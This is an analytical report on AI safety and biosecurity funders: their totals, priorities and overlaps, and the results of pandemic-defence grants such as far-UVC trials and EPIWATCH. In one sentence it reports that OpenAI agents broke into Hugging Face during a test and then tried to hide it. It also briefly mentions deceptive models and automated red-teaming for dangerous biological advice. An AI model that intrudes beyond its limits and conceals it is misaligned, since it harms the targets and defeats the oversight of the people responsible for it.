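The Long-Term Future Fund specialized in small grants to individuals and new projects. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each, close to the average of Foresight's first ten AI safety grants. Manifund, a grantmaking platform that keeps a list of AI safety funders, puts the fund's 2025 giving at only $1.2 million. The fund's managers stepped back in August 2026 and closed it. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes its successor, which started with about $1 million and will mostly make grants below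 $150,000.

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, it reports directing over $50 million to more than 50 projects in 2025. In *Frontier AI Fund*, it reports that one of its private funds raised $20 million in the nine months to September 2025 and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organizations.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Those companies and several philanthropists, including Tallinn, put a little over $10 million into its AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that a 2025 cohort of 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, received over $5 million.

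### What the OpenAI Foundation has promised and paid

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become one of the biggest donors in the field. It expects to spend $25 billion on "AI resilience" and life sciences in the years ahead. Its resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in mid-2026 that the foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in resilience grants.

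By the start of October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had not named any recipients, and Zaremba's essay was still the latest item about resilience on its website. The foundation may have paid some grants without announcing them, but no one can confirm any. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an outside summary of the field, treats the $130 million as grants already made, a stronger claim than Zaremba's.

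OpenAI has announced several other large sums that do not belong in the resilience total. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million in awards to 163 American non-profits for services, arts and journalism. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announce more than $125 million for scientific datasets. OpenAI the company has also committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, which consists of subsidized access to its own AI tools, training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. A water utility could use that help, but an independent laboratory could not spend it on researchers. Teraz.sk's *OpenAI podporí výskum proti zneužitiu AI na výrobu biologických zbraní* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also promised to support research against the use of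 AI to make biological weapons.

### Why the donors start with AI models

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Zaremba recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving this problem. He now considers it a central part of a larger task, because a badly aligned model could deceive people or pursue goals its developers never gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and tried to hide it. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped them, but a well-aligned model would not have attacked any target, which is the strongest reason for working on the model first.

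Alignment offers less protection against people who misuse an obedient model, for example to design a virus, so the donors also fund evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. One AI Safety Fund grant pays SecureBio to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Another funds a comparison of how well cybersecurity staff work with and without AI tools. Developers test their own models, but they have an obvious interest in a good result. Zaremba argues that the world also needs independent institutions to do this testing, which donors can fund.

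The case for funding governance is that a worrying test result changes little if companies can ignore it. According to a summary in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Tallinn's priorities include certified data centres, liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. Longview has supported policy advocacy in the United States, programmes that bring AI expertise into government, and discussions between Americans and Chinese about AI and arms control.

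The donors think all of this work is short of people. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out, and that a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on its grantmaking. It also expects much more money to arrive. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that new AI fortunes could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give. An organization needs time to hire and plan, so a dollar that helps start one now may be worth more than a dollar given in two years, when new donors will be looking for organizations to fund.

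This argument depends on future donations from others, and Coefficient Giving admits it is unclear how much money will come or when. If it doesn't come, many new organizations will compete for the same few donors. Even then, funders will have lost little on a small first grant, and the researchers it trained will still have their skills.

### What each donor pays for

The table combines reported totals with identifiable grants. It omits Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund because their announcements don't give the amount for each use, and the OpenAI Foundation because it has no confirmed resilience grants to classify.

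| Use | Coefficient Giving | SFF | AI Safety Fund, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported total | $351 million for AI and $65 million for biosecurity (2025) | $34.3 million (2025) | Over $5 million |
| Alignment and evaluation | $160 million to Resolution and over $70 million to Redwood Research (2026) | $2.6 million to FAR AI, METR and Palisade Research (2025) | 3 projects |
| Policy | $2.3 million to Global Shield (probably 2025) | $5.4 million to seven groups (2025) | None |
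| Biosecurity | $65 million (2025); over $150 million (2026, to about September) | About $2.6 million (2025) | 4 projects |
| Cybersecurity | Included in the AI total | $4.1 million for secure AI hardware (2024) | 3 projects |
| Privacy and decentralization | $615,000 for private AI audits (2025) | $275,000 to the Foresight Institute and the Plurality Institute (2025) | 1 project |
| Field-building | $10 million for an institute for mathematicians (2026); $442,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI (2025) | $489,000 to MATS and AI Safety Camp (2025) | None |

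Each grant appears once, under the use its title suggests. A grant for general support appears under the recipient's main work. SFF's policy figure is the total of its grants to recipients with "policy" or "governance" in their names. This total is too low because it excludes groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which received $772,000. Grants for biosecurity policy count as biosecurity because Coefficient Giving classifies them that way. The Frontier Model Forum gives no amounts for individual projects, so its column shows the number of projects. One of its four biosecurity projects, a benchmark for experiments designed by AI, could equally count as evaluation.

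SFF's biosecurity figure comes from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), whose compiler looked at the websites of all 89 recipients and assigned each one or two causes. The estimate for each cause is the average of the least and the most it could have received. For AI, this is $29.4 million, or 86 percent of the round. The range for biosecurity is $2.3 million to $2.9 million, and the lower figure consists entirely of grants to SecureBio and its partner SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. The compiler admits to knowing little about many of the recipients, but the ranges are narrow enough that a few mistakes would not change the overall result.

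### Which totals cannot be compared

Some of Coefficient Giving's commitments cover several years. It recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. If Coefficient Giving counts both sums in full in 2026, its total for that year will overstate what the two groups can spend by the end of it.

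SFF's $34.3 million is the total of its recommended grants. When SFF announced them, it had already paid $6.2 million as advances and expected to pay another $18.5 million. The remaining $9.7 million depended on recipients finding other donors whose gifts Tallinn would match. Longview's total differs because it includes money that others gave on its advice, and some of that went to work on nuclear weapons.

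Adding up the donors' totals would count some dollars twice. Open Philanthropy gave Longview $16 million for general support in October 2024, and *Grantmaking* shows FAR.AI passing Open Philanthropy's money on to university researchers. One of those researchers, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, is also on Foresight's list of past grantees.

Outside estimates need even more care. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counted about $400 million in AI grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and Manifund's later list has $409 million. Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million but does not mention policy in describing that figure, which may explain part of the gap. The bulletin estimated about $350 million for Longview in 2026 by doubling the $177 million increase in Longview's total over the first half of the year. Manifund now expects $200 million.

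### Money for the same defences

Coefficient Giving was funding defensive technology before Buterin coined d/acc, and much of what it supports would fit Balvi's list. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* records $3.43 million in February 2025 for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which reads the genetic material in samples such as wastewater to find new pathogens early. The observatory could in principle detect a virus before any doctor suspects one, whereas EPIWATCH, which Balvi supports, searches online reports and can only find outbreaks that somebody has already noticed. A far-UVC study at the University of Pretoria also received $754,525 in February 2025.

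Earlier grants by Open Philanthropy included $950,000 over two years to Blueprint Biosecurity, which works on far-UVC; $1 million for an influenza drug; and $2.3 million for drug research on interferon lambda, a protein the body uses against viruses. It also gave $400,000 for biosecurity projects to Convergent Research, which no d/acc fund is known to support.

Until recently, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity funding was similar in size to that of Balvi and Kanro. In 2024, Coefficient Giving made $30 million in biosecurity grants, while Kanro gave $20 million to Varro alone. By about September 2026, Coefficient Giving had committed more that year than Balvi and Kanro have disclosed since 2022.

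The OpenAI Foundation plans to enter the same field. Zaremba wants defences that work against any pathogen, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* uses the phrase "defensive acceleration". If the foundation funds the work Zaremba's essay calls for, it could soon pay for more clean-air work than Balvi has.

The donors also overlap in privacy, but less. Coefficient Giving gave the University of Illinois $615,000 for audits that use zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a developer prove a claim about its AI model to an auditor without handing over the model. Buterin's ucritter uses the same cryptographic method to protect people's personal data. The AI Safety Fund, half of whose named backers are large AI companies, gave the Institute for Decentralized AI a grant to work on ways to oversee networks of AI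 agents without a single overseer.

### Shared grantees

At least six of the Foresight Institute's listed past grantees also appear in SFF's 2025 round: the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MATS, Metaculus (a forecasting site), Sage (which explains AI progress to the public), and PIBBSS (which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety). SFF recommended $3.4 million for the six. It also recommended $175,000 for Foresight itself, so Tallinn helps pay for the work of choosing Foresight's grantees.

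The connection may soon become closer, because Foresight may share applications with Lightcone Commons if applicants agree. Oliver Habryka announced this new fund in 2026, and its first money came from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. It uses SFF's method of choosing grants but plans four rounds a year. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* adds that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers will work there part-time. A researcher who applies to Foresight for a desk in Berlin could therefore receive a grant from the core of mainstream AI safety philanthropy.

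Foresight paid FAR.AI $107,110 in 2024, far less than FAR.AI gets from larger donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the funders that made commitments to it in 2025.

### Openness and secrecy

Balvi asks for "maximal viable open-source" results, and Foresight now requires open-source publication from its grantees. Coefficient Giving does not mention open-source publication in its account of its priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may require more open-source work from companies based outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, but only to satisfy American charity law. The Transformative AI Fund promises to publish its grants, with exceptions for work that needs privacy.

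Much of this difference comes from the work itself. Faculty AI has an AI Safety Fund grant to automate the search for ways to make models give dangerous biological advice, and publishing every successful attempt would give others instructions. Publishing the design of an air cleaner carries no such risk. A rule that suits Balvi's grantees would do harm if applied to Faculty AI, so a fund that supports both kinds of project needs to decide case by case.

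Outsiders cannot check results that are kept secret. This matters most for the AI Safety Fund, because the companies that pay for it also build the models its grantees test. The Forum chooses projects through a review process and says it wants independent evaluations. Publishing the methods and overall results, and withholding only the dangerous details, would make that independence easier to believe.

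### Who holds control

Two projects on secure chips show the disagreement about central control. Both need hardware that nobody can secretly alter. Vensa, which Buterin supports, wants to use it to give a chip's owner more control and protect them from the manufacturer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* records $4.1 million in 2024 for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", secure parts in AI chips that could let outsiders, such as a regulator, check or restrict how the owner uses them.

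A d/acc donor would ask who holds the keys to such a system and what a bad government could do with them. Donors who support these chips might answer that someone training a dangerous model threatens everyone, so a chip's owner cannot have complete freedom in using it. An open design would help both sides, since citizens could confirm that a chip enforces only the rules their government has announced.

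OpenAI's biodefence programme involves a similar choice. OpenAI gives its biology model to vetted developers and American government partners, which keeps it away from many attackers. It also lets one company decide who counts as a defender, which conflicts with d/acc but not with def/acc.

Tallinn shares priorities with both sides. He supports off-switches and veto committees, but he also funds a "Freedom Track", in which three advisers look for ways to avoid "concentrations of authority" in governments and companies. In 2025 these advisers recommended $14 million, although the planned maximum was $4 million. That total overstates the support for decentralization, because their two largest recommendations were for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PIBBSS, which study AI risk more broadly. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million from the whole round.

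Both sides depend on a few rich people. Moskovitz and Tuna are Coefficient Giving's main funders, roughly as Buterin is Balvi's, though Coefficient Giving has many more staff and directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. SFF has a formal method for sharing funding decisions. In its 2025 round, twelve advisers estimated how much good another dollar to each applicant would do at each level of funding. Tallinn made similar estimates of how far to follow each adviser, and software combined all the estimates.

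A simplified case with one adviser shows how the division works. Suppose the adviser values the first dollar at 10 points for applicant A and 6 points for applicant B, and takes off one point for every $100,000 an applicant receives. SFF has $600,000 to give. Let a and b be the two grants in units of $100,000. The money does the most good when another dollar would be worth the same to either applicant:

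10 − a = 6 − b, with a + b = 6.

The solution is a = 5 and b = 1, so A gets $500,000 and B gets $100,000. Under the quadratic funding that Zuzalu's organizers used, the result would depend on how many people had given to each project. SFF's method can fund little-known work as long as an adviser understands it. But Tallinn chose whose opinion counted and could adjust the final amounts.

### Evidence before a grant

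Balvi and Foresight both presented themselves as faster and more willing to take risks than established funders, but that contrast has weakened. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman wants to encourage other mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Foresight's applicants wait about three months for a much smaller sum. SFF's full process takes six to eight months, but SFF also makes quick advances, and most recipients get the money within a month of approval.

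The mainstream donors also accept that many grants will fail. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to achieve enough to make up for the rest, an approach known as hits-based giving. Balvi's support for overlooked projects rests on much the same idea.

Balvi and Coefficient Giving still differ in what persuades them to act quickly, though only in degree. Coefficient Giving makes its largest grants to teams it already believes in. It gave $160 million to Geoffrey Irving's Resolution, which is new, because it had high confidence in the plan and wanted to "bet big from the start". Balvi backed PopVax, whose founder had no background in biology, but Coefficient Giving has supported PopVax too.

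Mainstream funds also get more outside evaluation. Giving What We Can, which advises individual donors, had evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the evaluation doesn't apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope. Nobody seems to have published a comparable evaluation of Balvi. A donor spending his own money doesn't owe the public one, but it could help other donors learn which overlooked projects were worth backing.

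### Policy work

Open Philanthropy's three largest biosecurity grants from 2023 to early 2025 went to organizations that mainly work on policy. The Council on Strategic Risks received $6.5 million, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience $5.1 million, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense $4.6 million. Together they got more than 20 times as much as the far-UVC study in Pretoria. Balvi and Kanro have disclosed no grants to policy groups.

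If clean air needs a building code to spread, as fire doors and sprinklers did, a funder who pays for a trial but not for the policy work that follows depends on others to do that work. Funding from Balvi and Coefficient Giving could therefore be more useful in combination.

D/acc funders and mainstream AI safety donors differ more sharply on AI policy, because some of the measures that mainstream donors support would give governments new powers over computing. Buterin's dispute with the Future of Life Institute, which received part of his SHIB, is about this kind of political work.

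### How soon powerful AI might arrive

Coefficient Giving thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within the next few years. In 2025 it set up a team to plan for that case, while its other AI teams plan for a wider range of arrival dates. It says most of its grants would be worth making even if such AI took longer to arrive. Foresight also assumes that time is short and favours projects that can show results within one to three years.

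A short deadline makes slow projects much less attractive. Suppose powerful AI has a 15 percent chance of arriving in any given year. A three-year project then has a 61 percent chance (0.85³) of finishing first. A ten-year project, such as the fully open chip supply chain that Huang describes, has about a 20 percent chance (0.85¹⁰). If a project finished after powerful AI arrived would be useless, a donor who believed these odds would need to expect about three times as much benefit from the ten-year project to prefer it.

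Many defences would still be useful then. An air cleaner removes a virus whether a person, an AI model or nature made it, and people may need it most after AI has made viruses easier to design. Short timelines are therefore a reason to build defences that are nearly ready and to be more selective about those that need a decade. Coefficient Giving's spending fits this view. While its AI timelines were shortening, its biosecurity grants grew fivefold in two years, almost as fast as its spending on AI safety.

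## What the pandemic-defence grants produced

Balvi's grantees are a fair place to look for nearly ready defences, since most have had three or four years to use their money. Balvi also asked them to share their work openly, so their results should be easier to find than a private company's.

To compare these very different projects, this section uses a rough scale with five stages: published finding, working prototype, trial in people or buildings, routine use, and ended. The scale measures how far a project has got, not how well it went, so a trial with a disappointing result still ranks above a promising prototype. A project counts as ended only if somebody has announced its closure.

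| Project | Furthest confirmed stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EPIWATCH | Routine use | A public dashboard, and data collection since 2016 |
| University of Maryland | Trial in people | An influenza experiment in a hotel, though Balvi's part in funding it is unconfirmed |
| Hospital disinfection in Barcelona | Trial in buildings | A test in operating theatres and patients' rooms |
| Open-source ultraviolet lamps | Working prototype | Kits for users in three countries |
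| Patient-Led Research Collaborative's fund | Published finding | An experiment in mice |
| Air monitors and cleaners in India | None | A plan for 15,000 devices |
| RaDVaC's vaccine designs | None since the grant | An announcement of the project's aims |
| UC San Diego's Airborne Institute | None since the gift | Plans, and findings that predate the gift |

The Barcelona study seems to be the only paper on PubMed, the main public index of medical research, that clearly names Balvi as a funder. Herrera and colleagues also thank the Barcelona company Biancoblas for funding. Their machine disinfects a room after a patient has left, which is called terminal disinfection. This may stop germs on surfaces from reaching the next patient, but the study provides little information about protecting people who share a room's air.

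A search for Balvi's name probably misses some of the research it funded. Researchers who receive Balvi's money through another organization often thank only that organization, and some papers have no clear funding statement.

### How air changes reduce infection

Engineers measure ventilation in air changes per hour, the volume of fresh air entering a room each hour divided by the room's volume. If the air is well mixed, n air changes an hour leave a fraction e^(−nt) of the original germs after t hours. One air change an hour leaves 37 percent after an hour, and six leave about 0.25 percent.

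Germicidal ultraviolet removes no air, but inactivating germs has the same effect on infection as replacing the air that carries them. Engineers therefore give its strength in equivalent air changes. Blake quotes an estimate by Donald Milton, Balvi's grantee at the University of Maryland, that existing lamps halve a room's germs in two minutes or less. Two minutes is a thirtieth of an hour, so the equivalent is

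n = ln 2 ÷ (1/30) ≈ 21 air changes per hour.

The Wells–Riley model turns air changes into a risk of infection. Its unit is the quantum, the dose that infects 63 percent of the people who inhale it. Suppose one infectious person gives off q quanta an hour in a room of volume V, and others breathe p cubic metres of air an hour for t hours. Each of them then has a risk of

P = 1 − e^(−qpt/nV).

If a pupil gives off 50 quanta an hour in a 200-cubic-metre classroom with one air change an hour, each classmate breathing half a cubic metre of air an hour would have a 53 percent chance of infection over a six-hour day. Six air changes an hour would reduce that to 12 percent, and adding Milton's 21 equivalent air changes an hour to the original one would reduce it to about 3 percent.

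The model's main weakness is its assumption that the air is well mixed. Someone talking face to face with an infected person inhales concentrated breath before any lamp or fan can act on it. Upper-room lamps, which shine only above people's heads, also depend on air currents to carry germs up into the light.

### The influenza trial in a Baltimore hotel

Milton's laboratory tried to measure how influenza passes between people, which researchers need to know before they can say how much clean air would help. *Evaluating modes of influenza transmission (EMIT-2)* (Lai, Sobhani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team housed healthy volunteers on one floor of a hotel for two weeks at a time and brought in people who had recently caught influenza. The two groups played cards, danced and talked in a sealed room with only 0.25 to 0.5 air changes an hour. Some of the healthy volunteers wore face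 shields and cleaned their hands every 15 minutes. If these volunteers had become infected as often as the others, the virus would probably have reached them through the air.

Finding infected people was very hard. In the first winter, the influenza season ended before the quarantine began. Of 505 people who expressed interest in becoming infected donors, the team admitted six, one of whom turned out to have a different virus. Five donors spent 82 hours in the room with 11 healthy volunteers. Carbon dioxide reached 5,300 parts per million, about 13 times the background level.

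None of the healthy volunteers caught influenza. Most of the donors had mild cases and rarely coughed, and the laboratory could grow virus from only one of their 16 breath samples. The volunteers were on average 15 years older than the donors and may have had more immunity. The fans that controlled the temperature also dispersed the concentrated breath near each donor.

The team's measurements suggest that an infection was unlikely. On the day with the most virus in the air, eight volunteers each inhaled an estimated 750 copies of the virus's genetic material. An earlier trial implied that one quantum was at least 140,000 copies. At 140,000 copies per quantum, the expected number of infections among the eight was about 0.04. Lai and colleagues consider a quantum as low as 10,000 copies reasonable, but even that raises the expected number to only about 0.6.

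The absence of infections is therefore not evidence that influenza rarely spreads through air. The team had planned to repeat the experiment with filters running, but without infections there was nothing for the filters to prevent. It now recommends younger volunteers, donors who cough and a room with less air movement, which could keep the next team from paying for another trial without infections. But the trial did not measure how much germicidal ultraviolet reduces infection, the question that matters most for Balvi's grant.

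### Lamps in care homes

Other researchers have tested the lamps in care homes, apparently without money from Balvi. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) summarizes a trial of upper-room lamps. Residents had 3.81 respiratory infections per zone per six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off. This 9 percent difference was too small for the researchers to conclude that the lamps had worked.

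The team added a second analysis afterwards, which pooled infections across all the cycles and found 0.32 fewer a week with the lamps on. Shoubridge and Rogers (2026), in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*, describe a significant reduction in what appears to be the same trial. The planned comparison deserves more weight, because choosing an analysis after seeing the data gives researchers more chances to find a favourable result. Even so, the pooled result is a good reason to run a longer trial.

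The effect could also be modest even if the lamps clean the air very well, because they were only in common areas and could not prevent infections that residents caught in their bedrooms. If residents catch a quarter of their infections in common areas, perfect lamps there would reduce the total by at most a quarter.

Results for far-UVC are more dramatic but less reliable. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, followed 635 residents of 12 Danish care homes for six months from November 2024. Ten homes made no changes, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in its common rooms and bedrooms. The team counted infections that led to hospital treatment.

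| Care homes | Residents | Infections | Infections per 10,000 resident-days | Rate compared with usual care, adjusted for age (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 470 | 600 | 86.2 | 1 |
| Lamps in common rooms | 76 | 12 | 10.4 | 0.12 (0.04–0.34) |
| Lamps in common rooms and bedrooms | 89 | 78 | 59.1 | 0.69 (0.23–2.07) |

There are several reasons to doubt the 88 percent reduction, which would make far-UVC one of the best defences against infection ever tested. The home with more lamps did worse than the home with fewer. The count included urinary infections, many of which come from bacteria already inside the patient's body, which lamps can't reach. The most successful home also cleaned its common rooms daily, more often than most of the other homes.

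The team tested each arrangement of lamps in only one home and did not assign homes at random, so they cannot separate the effect of the lamps from everything else about that home. Even if the lamps did nothing, there would be a one-in-six chance that one of the two homes with lamps had the lowest infection rate of the 12. The paper lists UV Medico, which makes the lamps, among its authors' affiliations. Kristensen and colleagues call their results preliminary and want a randomized trial.

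A randomized trial had already begun in Nova Scotia. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* describes a design that avoids most of the Danish trial's problems. The researchers randomly give each section of a care home either far-UVC lamps or identical-looking lamps that emit only visible light, and neither residents nor staff know which they have. The researchers will compare infections over three years. No results appear to be public yet.

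### What far-UVC has still to prove

No published randomized trial seems to show that far-UVC reduces infections in occupied rooms, though its ability to kill germs is well established. Kristensen and colleagues cite one experiment in which light of 0.1 to 2.7 microwatts per square centimetre removed living germs as fast as 35 to 184 air changes an hour would, and another, in an occupied space, that reached the equivalent of 1,480. The lamps in the Danish homes gave about 1 microwatt per square centimetre. These figures vary too widely for a building's owner to work out from them how many lamps to buy. They also measure the loss of living germs, not the number of people who fall ill.

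Far-UVC also produces ozone, which irritates the lungs. *The Impact of UVC Light on Indoor Air Chemistry* models a lamp of about the Danish strength in an occupied classroom with half an air change an hour. It predicts that the lamp would produce 0.33 milligrams of ozone an hour, which would react with skin and surfaces to form other pollutants. Ozone lingers longest in badly ventilated rooms, where the lamps would prevent most infections.

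Researchers have only begun to take measurements in ordinary rooms. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues tested commercial lamps in a small conference room with 1.3 air changes an hour (*Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, 2025). In the Danish homes, the first ozone readings were too low for the instrument to detect, and the team has since done a fuller assessment that it will publish separately.

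Lamps that keep within exposure limits appear safe for skin and eyes, but they could still irritate the eyes enough that people switch them off. Longview Philanthropy describes a request by Blueprint Biosecurity for experiments to find the exposure at which irritation begins, what causes it and how quickly it fades. The Danish trial might have helped answer these questions, but the team discarded its questionnaires about harm because the data were poor. The team found that residents or staff had unplugged a few lamps. It also switched the bedroom lamps off at night because their purple glow could disturb sleep.

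In November 2025 Blueprint Biosecurity awarded about $1 million to two teams through a programme called EXHALE. Neither team seems to have published results. A long trial in many buildings would cost much more than that, so the Nova Scotia experiment is more likely than either project to show whether far-UVC prevents illness.

### Outbreak warnings from news and social media

EPIWATCH has advanced further than Balvi's other projects. By late 2024 the University of New South Wales was using it to scan millions of news and social media items in more than 46 languages, according to UNSW's *Placing Australia at the forefront of digital public health* (2024). Its dashboard is open to the public.

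Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues (2025) used it to study 310 outbreaks whose cause nobody had yet identified, in *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022*. They argue that no other global system tracks such outbreaks. Tracking them is valuable because a new virus would first appear as an illness that doctors could not explain.

The study also shows how hard it is to act on such signals. The 310 outbreaks in three years amount to about two a week, and almost none will start a pandemic. To catch the dangerous one, a health agency would have to investigate them all. That may be affordable if the first check is a telephone call to a local hospital, but much less so if each outbreak needs a team with laboratory equipment.

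UNSW says EPIWATCH is "proven" to find signals earlier than laboratories or hospitals do. Some of the evidence for early detection is retrospective. In *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China*, for example, researchers searched for reports of pneumonia from before December 2019. They already knew which disease and country to look for, whereas an analyst at the time would have seen the same reports among thousands of others. *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance*, a review of the field, notes that Google Flu Trends, which tried to estimate influenza from internet searches, sometimes flagged noise as a signal.

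The best evidence for EPIWATCH would be a list of its alerts, including false alarms, with the date of each alert and of the first official report. It would also help to know whether any alert led a government to act sooner. *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness* finds no such evidence from a live outbreak for AI models that forecast Ebola. EPIWATCH detects outbreaks rather than forecasting them, but it needs the same kind of evidence.

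### Long Covid antibodies in mice

The studies that Patient-Led Research Collaborative supported include *Transfer of IgG from long COVID patients induces symptomology in mice*. Researchers in Amsterdam took IgG, the most common type of antibody in blood, from people with Long Covid and injected it into mice, which then developed symptoms. This suggests that antibodies cause some of the illness, perhaps by attacking the patient's own tissue.

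PolyBio's research group, which received $30 million, concentrates on persistent virus instead. The two explanations can both be true, since lingering virus might provoke harmful antibodies, but they suggest different treatments. Balvi funded some research outside its founder's preferred theory by letting patients choose studies, although it gave that research far less money.

Mice cannot report fatigue or confused thinking, which are among the symptoms that trouble patients most, so the result still has to be confirmed in people. A trial of a treatment that removes or blocks the antibodies would be a stronger test.

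### Projects with no confirmed result

In April 2022 Balvi agreed to put $1 million into air monitors and cleaners for Indian schools and hospitals. The Press Trust of India reported, in a story carried by LatestLY, that the startup ActiveBuildings would install 5,000 monitors and 10,000 cleaners within a year and serve up to a million people. The cleaners were Corsi–Rosenthal boxes, filters fixed around an ordinary fan. There appears to be no public report that they arrived.

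The plan was ambitious for its budget of $67 per air cleaner, including delivery. Each cleaner was to cover 60 square metres, and with a three-metre ceiling it would have to supply 1,080 cubic metres of clean air an hour to provide six air changes an hour. If the cleaners are in place, the monitors' readings could show whether they come close to that. The readings would be useful to other schools, and under its own rules, Balvi favours publishing them.

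The ultraviolet kits reached users. Kumar (2022), in *ETH Founder Buterin’s $100 Mln Shiba Inu Fund Backs Anti-COVID Efforts*, reported that the project had sent its open-source lamps to three countries, with changes to the design. This shows that a prototype existed, but not whether anyone measured the lamps' output or uses them regularly.

The same round of grants included $2.5 million for RaDVaC to make vaccines easier to develop around the world. An open vaccine design would be most valuable if an independent laboratory had made the vaccine and tested it in people. The announcement gave only the project's aims, so RaDVaC cannot receive a higher rating without later evidence of such a test.

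Much the same is true of the Airborne Institute. Before UC San Diego announced Balvi's $15 million grant, one of the institute's directors, Kim Prather, had found bacteria from sewage in nearly three-quarters of airborne particles near a polluted Californian beach, and the other, Rommie Amaro, had simulated the Covid virus inside a droplet. This work made the institute a sensible choice for a grant, but did not result from it. The institute planned to develop a standard method for sampling airborne germs, so that measurements from different places would be comparable. If it published the method and other laboratories adopted it, that would be a good sign that the grant had worked.

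### What Balvi's money changed

EPIWATCH would exist without Balvi. It has collected data since 2016, six years before the gift, and more than three-quarters of the period that Honeyman and colleagues studied came before Buterin's money was announced. The Australian government has also supported the team, with a grant of A$799,000 (Kirby Institute, *Australian Government awards almost $800,000 to AI development for early pandemic detection*). But UNSW (2022) valued Balvi's gift at A$5.3 million, more than six times as much. Balvi's money probably made EPIWATCH larger and helped it improve faster, though no public account shows which features it paid for.

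Milton had also been working on germicidal ultraviolet for years and had installed it in his laboratory before the grant. The $9.4 million gift probably allowed him to do more, but nobody outside the project can say what. Balvi's influence is easiest to see in the patients' fund, because few other donors would have let people with Long Covid award $2 million. Even so, the Dutch government's health research agency helped pay for the fund's mouse study.

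Far-UVC only partly supports Balvi's argument that established funders neglect projects like these. Less than a year after Balvi's gift to Maryland, Research Nova Scotia (2023), a public body, announced a further $1.1 million for trials in care homes. On paper, its trial is better suited to determining whether far-UVC works than anything Balvi is known to have funded. Balvi could strengthen its case by publishing what happened to the applicants it turned down. If most of them found money elsewhere, its grants mattered less than they seem to.

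### A pandemic worse than Covid

Air cleaning matters more when a virus spreads more easily. If the sick pupil in the classroom described above gave off 500 quanta an hour instead of 50, each classmate would face a 71 percent risk of infection with six air changes an hour, a good standard for an ordinary building. The risk would fall to 29 percent with 22 air changes an hour and to 7 percent with 100, which far-UVC might reach. Ventilation alone cannot practically provide that much clean air.

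Lamps would nevertheless only slow a severe pandemic. Lai and colleagues put the reproduction number of seasonal influenza, the average number of people each case infects, at about 1.3. If lamps in public buildings prevented 30 percent of all infections, that number would fall to 0.91 and the outbreak would shrink. For a virus that started at 3, roughly as Covid did, it would fall to 2.1 and the virus would keep spreading. But after ten rounds of infection, there would be about 1,700 new cases for each original one instead of 59,000. That would give scientists more time to make a vaccine and hospitals more time to prepare.

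Early warning would add to that time if governments acted on it. EPIWATCH would be less helpful against a virus that spreads for weeks before causing noticeable illness. Open vaccine designs could let more countries make their own doses, but only where factories, ingredients and regulators were ready.

The lamps need to be installed before a pandemic starts. The companies that make them are small, and every hospital, school and shop could suddenly want them at once, so most of the protection in the first months would go to buildings that already had them.

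## Whether investors can pay for defences that everyone benefits from

Companies will make most of the lamps, vaccines and detectors needed in a pandemic, whoever pays for the research behind them. Entrepreneurs First (EF) and other investors think companies can raise most of the money too. Whether they can depends on how much of a defence's benefit goes to people who will pay for it.

### What companies do well

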